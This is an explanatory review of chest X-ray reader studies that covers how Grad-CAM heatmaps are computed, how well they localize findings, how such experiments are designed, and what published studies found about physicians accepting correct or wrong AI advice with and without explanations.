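# Heatmaps and other explanations of AI advice in chest X-ray reader studies

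## What a reader study measures and what the AI displays

Computer programs now advise physicians on what a chest X-ray shows. Such a program is usually a neural network trained on many thousands of X-rays with known findings. It gives a finding, sometimes with a probability, and the physician decides what to do with it. The network can be wrong, and nobody can tell how it reached a finding by inspecting its millions of numerical settings. Developers therefore often add what are usually called explanations to help the physician judge the advice, such as a coloured patch over part of the image, a rectangle, a comparison image, or a sentence of reasons. Researchers test whether explanations help by running reader studies, experiments in which physicians interpret a fixed set of images whose correct answers the researchers know.

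There is less evidence on AI explanations than their popularity suggests. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies, across all of medical imaging, in which clinicians evaluated an AI explanation. They excluded another 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had taken part in the evaluation. They found that clinicians often think better of the AI when the display highlights parts of the image, but the link between these displays and clinicians' decisions remains unclear.

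### One piece of advice, six displays

For example, a 63-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough. His chest X-ray shows a white area high in the right lung, and the AI displays the advice "right upper lobe pneumonia".

The program could show only the diagnosis, or it could add a score, such as 85%. It could draw a bounding box around the white area, or overlay a heatmap (also called a saliency map) on the image, with the warmest colours on the regions that most influenced its output. It could show a typical example of right upper lobe pneumonia next to the patient's image and state that the two look alike. It could also give a written reason, such as a dense opacity above the fissure that separates the upper lobe from the middle one. The diagnosis is the same in each case, so if physicians do better with one display than with another, and nothing else differs, the display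 caused the difference.

The box and the heatmap are local explanations because they show which part of this image the advice is based on. The typical example is a global explanation because it shows how the system decides in general, by comparing images with a standard example of each diagnosis. The term "global" is a little loose here, since the physician still sees an example chosen for this one diagnosis. A score alone is neither local nor global, because it shows how sure the program is but not why. A written reason can name a place in the image, as a box does, but it can also describe size, severity and alternative diagnoses, which a heatmap cannot.

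### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Most heatmaps in this literature come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for ordinary photographs. They wanted to help people judge how much to trust a network, and in their tests the method helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

Grad-CAM works on a network that already classifies images. The network's last stage before its output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. The chest X-ray network that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues built for the reader study in *Fool Me Once?* (2024) has 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The network uses these maps to compute a score y for each finding, such as pneumonia.

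The method first asks how much the pneumonia score would rise if the value in one cell of one feature map rose slightly. That quantity is the gradient. Averaging the gradient over all the cells of feature map Aₖ gives the map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Z is the number of cells, 49 for a 7 by 7 grid. A map whose pattern speaks for pneumonia gets a positive weight, and a map whose pattern speaks against it a negative one. Grad-CAM then adds up all the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero:

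L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values 4 and 1 has a total of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright, while a cell with values 0 and 3 has a total of −0.6 and stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because they want only the evidence in favour of the finding. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells, and colours it.

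The enlarged heatmap lacks fine detail. A chest X-ray measures roughly 35 by 43 centimetres, so one cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 5 by 6 centimetres of the patient. A nodule two centimetres across fills a tenth of that. Even if a single cell holds all the evidence, blending spreads its colour over an area two cells wide and two high. The resulting soft patch can indicate an upper lobe but cannot trace the edge of anything. *Chester* (2019), which describes a chest X-ray program that runs on the user's own computer, attributes the imprecision of a closely related method to the same cause, since successive layers of the network shrink the image and the display then enlarges what is left. Finer grids help only somewhat. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues stretched Grad-CAM maps of 14 by 14 cells over images of about 2,000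 by 2,000 pixels, and still suspected that the stretching caused much of the poor fit.

A second limit, unrelated to resolution, is that a Grad-CAM heatmap may not provide an independent check on the AI's score. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) explains this for the common type of network that averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights wₖ to get the score. In such a network, the Grad-CAM weights equal the wₖ up to a constant. Summing the weighted map over all the cells, before negative values are removed, therefore gives back the score, apart from a fixed offset and a factor for the number of cells. Because the heatmap is the same score spread over the image, it can show a physician where the evidence lies but not whether the evidence is good. A confident false alarm produces a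 strong patch, just as a confident correct diagnosis does.

### Where the model looked, where the disease is, and what an expert drew

A Grad-CAM heatmap is meant to show which regions of an X-ray raised the network's score, and it is faithful if those regions really did so. They are not necessarily the regions that show disease. A network can diagnose pneumonia correctly from something other than the lungs, such as a piece of equipment that is more common among sicker patients. A faithful heatmap will then highlight the equipment, and a physician who notices this can use it to see what the AI relied on, but not to learn about the patient.

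Researchers approximate the true location of the disease in the patient by asking radiologists to outline it, but these outlines vary too. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared two groups of radiologists who had outlined the same findings under the same instructions, and one group's outlines were a median of 68% as large as the other's. Saporta and colleagues point out that a low overlap score between a heatmap and an outline can also have two explanations. The network may have relied on the wrong part of the image, or it may have relied on the right part and the heatmap method may have shown it incorrectly.

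In some reader studies there is no network at all. The researchers write the advice themselves, and a radiologist draws the box that the fictitious AI supposedly produced. Such a box shows where an expert would point when defending the diagnosis. If the advice is deliberately wrong, the expert has to pick a believable spot for a disease that the patient does not have. This makes for a clean experiment, because the researchers control exactly what the physicians see. But a benefit from hand-drawn boxes carries over to computed heatmaps only as far as the heatmaps land where an expert would have pointed. (Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate yet another property, explanation correctness, meaning how far the content of an explanation is clinically true whether or not the diagnosis is.)

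### How well heatmaps find chest findings

Benchmarks score how well a heatmap matches the radiologists' outline of a finding in two main ways. The hit rate is the share of findings for which the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline. Intersection over union, a stricter measure, divides the area the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

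Early results were poor. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared how well several saliency methods located pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. The best method scored 0.224 (higher is better), while a network trained directly on outlines scored 0.404. Using the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data for every patient scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the methods. Saporta and colleagues then tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven did worse overall than radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small, irregular in shape or present in several places at once.

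Qiu tested how much of a heatmap's good score comes from position alone. The heart is always in about the same place, so a box at a fixed spot passes a loose overlap test for an enlarged heart every time. Qiu therefore moved each heatmap's box elsewhere, keeping its size, and checked whether the original box scored better. On seven findings where a fixed box is not enough to pass, Grad-CAM beat the moved box on only two to four, depending on the network and the overlap measure. On a second image collection, radiologists passed this test for four to seven of the seven or eight findings counted, while Grad-CAM passed for two of eight or three of ten.

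*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a much better result for a Thai system, whose heatmaps found 77.9% of lesions at an intersection over union of 0.5, ranging from 64% for pneumothorax to 89% for lung opacity. In Qiu's experiments, Grad-CAM reached that overlap for 12% of 984 annotated findings. Some of the difference may be real progress, but the two percentages come from different images and probably from different rules for turning a blurred patch into a region. Raising the cut-off for counting a point as "hot" from 50% to 65% of the map's range reduced Qiu's figure from 12% to 5% on the same heatmaps. Many Grad-CAM boxes also failed simply because they were too large. At the 50% cut-off, they had a median of 2.8 times the area the radiologist had marked, and a box that large cannot score above 1/2.8, or 0.36, however well it is centred.

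In the latest measurement, from November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. The hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer design. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's hit rate varied widely. It was 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data and 5% for pleural thickening in Hanoi.

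Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a heatmap looks different when the AI is wrong. They measured how strongly the heat concentrates on the chest, rather than the shoulders or image margins, and used this to separate correct positive findings from false alarms. On their scale, a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For the convolutional network, heat concentration scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence scored higher at each site. The measure is crude because heat on the wrong lobe still counts as heat on the chest, an error a radiologist might notice. They ran no reader study, so their work doesn't show how physicians interpret such maps.

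### How a reader study is built

A reader study needs a reference standard, the answers that count as correct. A panel of experienced radiologists usually sets it, sometimes using later scans or laboratory results. Panel members should not also serve as readers. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, for instance, the radiologists who set the reference standard did not serve as readers.

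A reader study also needs something to compare the AI with. In an unaided arm, physicians read the X-rays without any advice, which shows how they perform on their own. But comparing this arm with one that gets both AI advice and a heatmap measures the combined effect of the advice and the heatmap, and the advice alone may account for the whole gain. To isolate the heatmap's effect, the study also needs an arm with the same advice and no heatmap.

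The arms can consist of the same people or different people. In a within-reader comparison, every physician works under every condition, so differences in skill cancel out. But a reader who recognises an X-ray may recall the earlier answer, so researchers leave a gap between sessions, called the washout. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* gives at least one month as common practice. Even with a washout, if the unaided session always comes first, the effect of practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the AI. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a study of CT scans, addressed this by having each reader interpret half the cases with AI and half without, then swap a month later. Kayser and colleagues avoided repeats by showing each of their 85 doctors and medical students 80 different X-rays, 20 under each of four displays in random order. The participants believed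 that each display belonged to a different AI.

In a between-reader comparison, each physician sees only one display, so nothing can carry over from one display to another and nobody can guess what the researchers are comparing. But the groups differ in skill by chance, so detecting a modest effect takes many more physicians than a within-reader comparison does.

Researchers plant wrong advice in these studies because a good AI rarely makes mistakes, and waiting for natural errors would require a huge number of images. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, used 90 X-rays and altered the AI results to include eight false positives, where the AI reports a cancer that is absent, and four false negatives, where it misses one. Its findings about missed cancers therefore rest on four images. The AI can mark a false positive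 with a box or a heatmap, but it normally leaves the image unmarked when it misses a cancer.

Two studies that both display boxes can differ in the size, shape and number of the boxes, in how close they sit to the abnormality, and in whether physicians see them from the start or only after first reading the image without them. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious regions, warns that results may depend on these details.

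### Reading the numbers

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal images that the reader calls normal. Accuracy, the share of all images that the reader gets right, can mislead when most images are normal. If 20 of 100 X-rays are abnormal, a reader who calls every X-ray normal is 80% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the same reader scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing would score on average.

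A study of AI advice can also count two further errors, overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Some readers who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone, and only an unaided arm can show how many. Many studies also record reading time, physicians' confidence and ratings of usefulness. Some use composite measures such as simple trust, which captures how quickly a physician's diagnosis aligns with or departs from the AI's.

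Several studies report effects as coefficients on the log-odds scale, usually written β. The odds of a correct diagnosis are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a 50% chance of being right gives odds of 1 and a 90% chance gives odds of 9. A coefficient of β multiplies the odds by e^β, so zero means no effect and a negative value means harm. A β of 0.7 doubles the odds, which raises a physician's chance of being right from 50% to 67%, but only from 90% to 95%. Because the change in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy, readers also need the raw percentages. An interaction coefficient measures how much one effect depends on something else, for example how much more a box helps when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

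That last comparison matters more than any overall figure. A display that makes physicians readier to follow the AI will help them when the advice is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and total accuracy blends the two in whatever proportion the researchers chose. Imagine two displays. With display A, physicians are correct in 80% of cases when the advice is right and 60% when it is wrong. With display B the figures are 92% and 24%. Their overall accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right:

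| Share of advice that is right | Overall accuracy, display A | Overall accuracy, display B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 87% | 77% | 83% |

When the AI is right in 75% of cases, the two displays give the same result, although physicians with display B accept wrong advice far more often. The other two rows use accuracy rates from real studies. Kayser and colleagues set their AI to be right in 70% of cases, and the AI in the lung cancer pilot was right in 78 of 90 (87%). With the same physicians and the same two displays, the results would have favoured A in one study and B in the other.

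## How far physicians follow AI advice that carries no explanation

Two large chest X-ray experiments show how physicians respond to AI advice without a heatmap or a box. In one, physicians read a diagnosis that was sometimes deliberately wrong. In the other, radiologists saw the probabilities that a real neural network had computed, including its mistakes.

### Eight patients, two wrong diagnoses

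For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 265 physicians at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists (task experts) and 127 were internists or emergency physicians (task non-experts), who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Most were early in their careers, and about 72% were aged 25 to 34.

Each physician reviewed eight vignettes online, each with a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice that gave findings and a primary diagnosis. The X-rays came from MIMIC, a public collection. Three radiologists proposed candidate cases after several rounds of review, and the researchers chose the final eight with a senior radiologist. Six other radiologists then checked that both the correct and the incorrect advice sounded plausible. Some cases involve known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart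 and the top of the lungs, so the set is probably harder than what physicians see on an ordinary day. Later studies that added explanations to the advice, including *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reused these vignettes.

Each physician received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two randomly selected cases. The incorrect diagnoses came with invented findings to support them. The advice therefore included some written justification, but no markings on the image and no account of how the AI had reached its conclusion.

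Gaube and colleagues also varied the stated source of the advice. They told some physicians that all of it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing on par with experts in the field. Human experts had in fact written all the advice, and the wording was the same under either name.

Physicians did much better with right advice than with wrong advice. The gap was 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues also report how many physicians rejected both wrong diagnoses and how many rejected neither, and from these shares and the gaps one can work out the approximate accuracy of each group:

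| | Radiologists | Internists and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | about 50% | about 38% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected neither | 28% | 42% |

Radiologists accepted wrong advice about half the time, and internists and emergency physicians accepted it in roughly five cases out of eight. Physicians rejected correct advice less often, but the internists and emergency physicians still did so about a quarter of the time.

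Physicians' true accuracy under wrong advice was probably slightly lower than 50% and 38%. They stated whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and, if not, gave their own. The scoring counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong.

The experiment had no unaided arm, so it cannot show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes alone. Still, the advice must have changed many diagnoses, because physicians scored 40 points lower on the cases with wrong advice. If they had ignored the advice, they would have scored at least as well on those cases as on the others, since they only had to disagree with the wrong advice but had to reach the same diagnosis as the right advice. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting.

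### Ratings and behaviour come apart

Physicians rated each piece of advice on seven-point scales for how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and how likely they were to consult it again. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI. The other physicians showed a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or from Dr. Johnson made no detectable difference to either group's accuracy, and radiologists followed both about equally often.

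Asking physicians how much they trust an AI may not show how much it affects their diagnoses. A display may improve their opinion of the AI without changing their diagnoses, or sway them even if they dislike it. Wrong advice also seems to sway physicians when it doesn't come from AI. Gaube and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which a physician who starts from a suggested diagnosis looks for features that fit it. They note that physicians usually look at an image before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software can show its answer before they have looked.

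Physicians were less confident in their incorrect diagnoses than in their correct ones. Gaube and colleagues see this as an opportunity for tools that show how uncertain their advice is.

Gaube and colleagues' claim that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice has weaker support. Each physician was given only two wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would reject both and 25% neither, by luck alone. The observed share was 28% for each. For the other physicians, a uniform 38% chance of rejection predicts 14% and 39%, and the observed shares were 17% and 42%. These results may reflect a stable difference between individuals, but it is small, and none of the traits measured in the study predicted who was susceptible. The effect of advice varied more visibly between cases. Physicians did fairly well on one vignette whatever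 the advice, but on two where the abnormality lay in a known blind spot, they did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice.

### Probabilities instead of diagnoses

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with an unaided arm. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and used the records of 324 patients from Stanford. The readings are public as the Collab-CXR dataset.

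The AI was CheXpert, a network from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It displayed only a probability for each finding on a list. Before starting, the radiologists read about the network's performance in earlier tests and looked at fifty example X-rays with its output.

Radiologists read each X-ray under one of four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or the image with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The researchers arranged the readings in three ways:

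- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The repeated readings show how one radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the AI's probability appears.

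Radiologists gave a probability for each finding using a slider. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. A radiologist's error is how far their probability was from that standard, so giving 30% to an absent finding is an error of 0.30. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (an abnormal white area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs.

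The average error was 0.226 without AI or clinical history. Adding the AI's probabilities raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which amounts to no effect. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The radiologists did take the AI into account, as their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's when its probabilities were shown. Readings with the AI took about six seconds longer, on a base of roughly two and a half minutes.

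The result is surprising because the AI was better than most of the radiologists it advised. It ranked a random X-ray with the finding above a random X-ray without it 85% of the time, and 78% of the radiologists did worse. But this comparison depends on the standard used to judge the readings. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the pooled opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The average effect of the AI also varies with the standard, from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019, but no standard they tried produced a substantial gain.

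The average stayed flat because improvements in some cases offset declines in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability near zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the scale. They also improved when they had been unsure on their own, and got worse when they had been confident, usually correctly, that the finding was absent.

### Counting the same shadow twice

More information should not make a rational reader worse on average, and it certainly should not do so predictably for one range of AI outputs. To locate the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions:

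log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The evidence term measures how much more likely the AI's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the AI evidence that is new. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

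Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of an opacity at 20%, while the AI puts it at 40%. About 15% of cases have an opacity, so the AI's 40% taken by itself is evidence for one, and under the fitted weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 30%. But the AI may have given 40% because of the same shadow the radiologist had already considered and mostly dismissed. In that case the AI's output adds no new information, and the radiologist has counted the shadow twice.

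Underweighting alone could not have caused the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough can only change a decision for the better. Double counting, however, can lead a radiologist to move in the wrong direction. By the model's estimates, this happened in 22.5% of readings, and the AI raised the error in those by 0.042. In another 25.1%, the radiologist moved in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the step could be too large, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel, so the average effect appears to be close to zero.

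The finding that radiologists double count is more robust than the finding that they give the AI's advice less weight than their own judgment. When Agarwal and colleagues first corrected the radiologists' probabilities for being systematically too high or too low, the weights on the AI's advice (b) and on the radiologists' own judgment (d) were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The model with double counting still fitted best.

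Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would do better to give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. This follows from their data, but it assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. The radiologists in the study had seen fifty examples and received no feedback as they worked, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would help. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem and treats how the AI's output appears to the human as a choice to make case by case.

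The two experiments seem to disagree about whether physicians rely on AI too much or too little, probably largely because they presented the advice differently. Gaube and colleagues offered one named diagnosis with supporting findings and asked whether the physician agreed. The other experiment gave a list of probabilities. A physician can discount a 40% probability on a list more easily than a named diagnosis, and doesn't have to reject it openly.

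### Who gains

In the same data, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied which of 140 radiologists the AI helped. On a 100-point error scale, its effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better across all findings. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of that spread is noise, but after a statistical correction for it, the half of radiologists who gained most still improved by about 0.5 points on average, while the other half got worse by about 0.4.

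Years of experience, specialism in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from the AI's advice, and neither did unaided skill. Yu and colleagues found a strong association between unaided skill and improvement when they measured both on the same readings, but it was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Using the same readings makes weak readers appear to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to read a case badly without the AI will probably do better on the second reading, with or without help. The AI's mistakes were a better predictor. The further its probability was from the truth, the less the radiologists gained.

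Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, went back to all 227 radiologists in November 2026 and added a second trait, calibration, which is how close a radiologist's average confidence is to their accuracy. Accuracy over 15 findings rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. It is plausible that calibration helps, since radiologists who know how often they are wrong should be better at judging when to follow the AI.

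The evidence for calibration is limited. When the three groups of radiologists are analyzed separately, the association is significant only in the group that always read the case a second time with the AI. Under another standard measure of calibration, the association is no longer significant. Gains in accuracy are also hard to interpret. Across 13 of the 15 findings combined, the Mount Sinai panel judged a finding present only about 4% of the time, so a gain may largely reflect fewer false alarms.

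No one can yet predict which radiologists AI advice will help, so researchers who show different displays to different groups cannot match the groups on how likely they are to benefit. Any test of a heatmap also has to account for how often radiologists follow wrong advice without one. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses even though the images had no marks on them.

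## Correct advice with and without a mark on the image

Several of the researchers behind the eight vignettes reused them two years later to test the effect of marking the image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), every physician received the same written findings and diagnosis for a given case, but only some saw arrows on the X-ray. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 internists and emergency physicians, again from the United States and Canada.

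### Arrows drawn by a radiologist

A senior radiologist on the team wrote the findings and diagnoses and drew arrows pointing at the area that led to each diagnosis. Six other radiologists checked that everything was correct. No model was involved, but about half of the physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, the fictitious radiologist Gaube and colleagues had used in 2021. The arrows always marked the right area, which computed heatmaps often fail to do, so the results describe a local explanation at its best.

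The experiment had a two-by-two design that varied whether the image had arrows and whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Each physician saw only one label. Four of each physician's eight cases, chosen at random, had arrows.

All the advice was correct because the researchers wanted to test an ideal scenario. They also worried that a wrong diagnosis among only eight cases would make physicians think the adviser was incompetent.

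The analysis excluded two cases. One X-ray was normal, so an arrow had nothing to point at, and a technical fault removed the arrows from the other. That left 1,332 diagnoses by 222 physicians on six cases. All six patients had an abnormality, so the experiment can't show how marks affect the reading of a normal chest.

The scoring was the same as in 2021, and agreeing with the advice counted as accurate even if the physician modified it slightly. Because the advice was always correct, accuracy was the share of cases in which physicians accepted it. A physician who accepted the advice in all eight cases without opening an image would have scored 100%.

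### How much the arrows helped

The researchers reported exact accuracy for three of the combinations below. The fourth, about 77%, is 86.8% minus the two average gains. The same subtraction for radiologists gives 88.05%, compared with the reported 88.00%. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| | Radiologists | Internists and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
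| Arrows, AI label | 94.6% | 86.8% |
| No arrows, human label | 88.0% | about 77% |
| Average gain from arrows | 3.4 points (−0.9 to 7.7) | 5.7 points (0.2 to 11.1) |
| Average gain from the AI label | 3.2 points (−1.2 to 7.5) | 4.2 points (−1.2 to 9.7) |

The main analysis pooled both groups in a logistic regression that allowed for differences in skill between physicians and in difficulty between cases. In this model, arrows multiplied the odds of an accurate diagnosis by 2.30 (95% interval 1.37 to 3.85), and being a radiologist multiplied them by 2.20 (1.40 to 3.47).

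The 2.30 is the effect of arrows only for advice with the human label, because the model also includes an interaction between arrows and label. The effect for advice with the AI label is 2.30 multiplied by the interaction, 0.57, or about 1.3. The researchers don't report an interval for that figure, but a rough calculation from the intervals they do report gives 0.8 to 2.2. The experiment therefore does not clearly show that arrows helped when physicians believed the advice came from an AI. It also doesn't show that arrows helped less with the AI label than with the human label, since the interval for the interaction, 0.27 to 1.20, includes 1, which would mean no interaction. If the label doesn't change the effect of arrows, the two estimates can be averaged, and arrows multiply the odds by about 1.8 (roughly 1.2 to 2.5).

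The same caution applies to the effect of the AI label, which multiplied the odds by 2.10 (1.22 to 3.59) when there were no arrows, but only by about 1.2 when there were. The 2021 experiment found no detectable effect of the label on accuracy, and in 2023 neither group showed a significant effect when analyzed separately.

The researchers also point out that internists and emergency physicians who saw arrows and the AI label (86.8%) came close to radiologists who saw neither (88.0%). This compares one group's best condition with the other's worst. When both groups saw arrows and the label, radiologists scored 94.6%, almost eight points higher.

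### Why radiologists gained less

The claim in the paper's title is based on a gain with a p-value of 0.042 among the non-radiologists and one of 0.120 among the radiologists. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) explain in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is practically the same size in both, so a claim that the groups differ needs a direct test of the difference. The regression has no term for whether arrows helped one profession more than the other. The approximate intervals in the table give a difference in gain of 2.3 points, with an interval from about −5 to 9. That is compatible with non-radiologists gaining much more, and also with radiologists gaining more. The team had planned for 128 physicians in each group and acknowledges that it may have missed small effects, especially between the professions.

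The researchers suggest that the difference, if real, is a ceiling effect, with radiologists already so accurate that arrows could improve little. The published figures allow a rough test of this. If the effects of arrows and label simply add up, radiologists rejected the correct advice in about 10% of cases without arrows and 7% with them. For the other physicians, the rates were about 21% and 15%. The arrows therefore removed about a third of the radiologists' errors and a little over a quarter of the others', and multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.5 in both groups. On these numbers, the arrows helped both groups about equally in proportion to their errors, and non-radiologists gained more percentage points because they had twice as many errors to remove.

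The hardest of the six cases fits this explanation. Physicians did much worse on it than on the others, and the arrows seem to have helped radiologists substantially with it. But this is one case, read by about fifty radiologists with arrows and about fifty without, and the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

The researchers also suggest that radiologists don't need the arrows. A radiologist who reads that there is an opacity behind the heart knows where to look, while an internist may find it harder to locate the finding on the image from the text. If this were the only reason, arrows should add little for radiologists even on difficult cases, but the result for the hardest case suggests otherwise. An experiment with many difficult X-rays could separate the two explanations, but the researchers note that an artificially hard set would be less like ordinary practice.

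Studies that compare AI assistance with no assistance also find that less experienced readers tend to gain more. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial system that draws boxes on chest X-rays. Several of them work for the company that makes it. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With assistance, internists improved from 0.800 to 0.895 and radiologists from 0.865 to 0.900.

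In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI helped junior readers more than senior ones, which the arrow experiment did not. Eighteen readers at a Taiwanese hospital, from radiologists to junior radiographers, looked for pneumothorax without AI and then, a month later, with an AI that displayed a heatmap. AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.1 for junior readers and 1.4 for senior ones, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Because the comparison uses odds, it is less easily explained by senior readers having fewer errors to correct. However, the session with AI always came second. Readers also received the advice and the heatmap together, so the juniors may have benefited from the advice itself, regardless of the heatmap.

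The pattern is less regular across medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. AI improved performance more for non-experts in six studies, more for experts in two, and about equally for both in nine. In one of the reviewed studies, explanations of uncertain AI advice helped experts but not non-experts.

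### Ratings and confidence

Physicians rated the advice on the same seven-point scales as in the 2021 experiment. Arrows raised the average rating by 0.25 points (0.11 to 0.39). In separate analyses, internists and emergency physicians rated advice with arrows 0.24 points higher. Radiologists rated it 0.11 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers write in their abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, and Morton repeated the claim for a trade audience in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The results don't support the claim, since the estimated difference is 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Morton also attributes the gains of 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points to the AI label, but they came from the arrows.

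In 2021 radiologists had rated advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it. The researchers think this difference disappeared in the later experiment because all the advice was correct. To check, they compared ratings of correct advice without arrows across the two experiments. Advice labelled as coming from an AI averaged 4.96 when physicians also saw wrong diagnoses and 5.28 when they did not, while advice labelled as human stayed at about 5.3. So physicians may hold mistakes against an AI more than against a colleague. The two samples consisted of different people, recruited two years apart, but differences in their measured attitudes to AI or knowledge of it did not explain the change in ratings.

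Arrows hardly affected physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, with an estimated effect of 0.06 points on a seven-point scale (−0.09 to 0.20). This surprised the researchers, who had expected that showing the relevant area would make physicians surer about accepting or rejecting the advice. But the arrows changed only about one diagnosis in twenty, so even a full-point rise in those cases would have moved the average by just 0.05 points.

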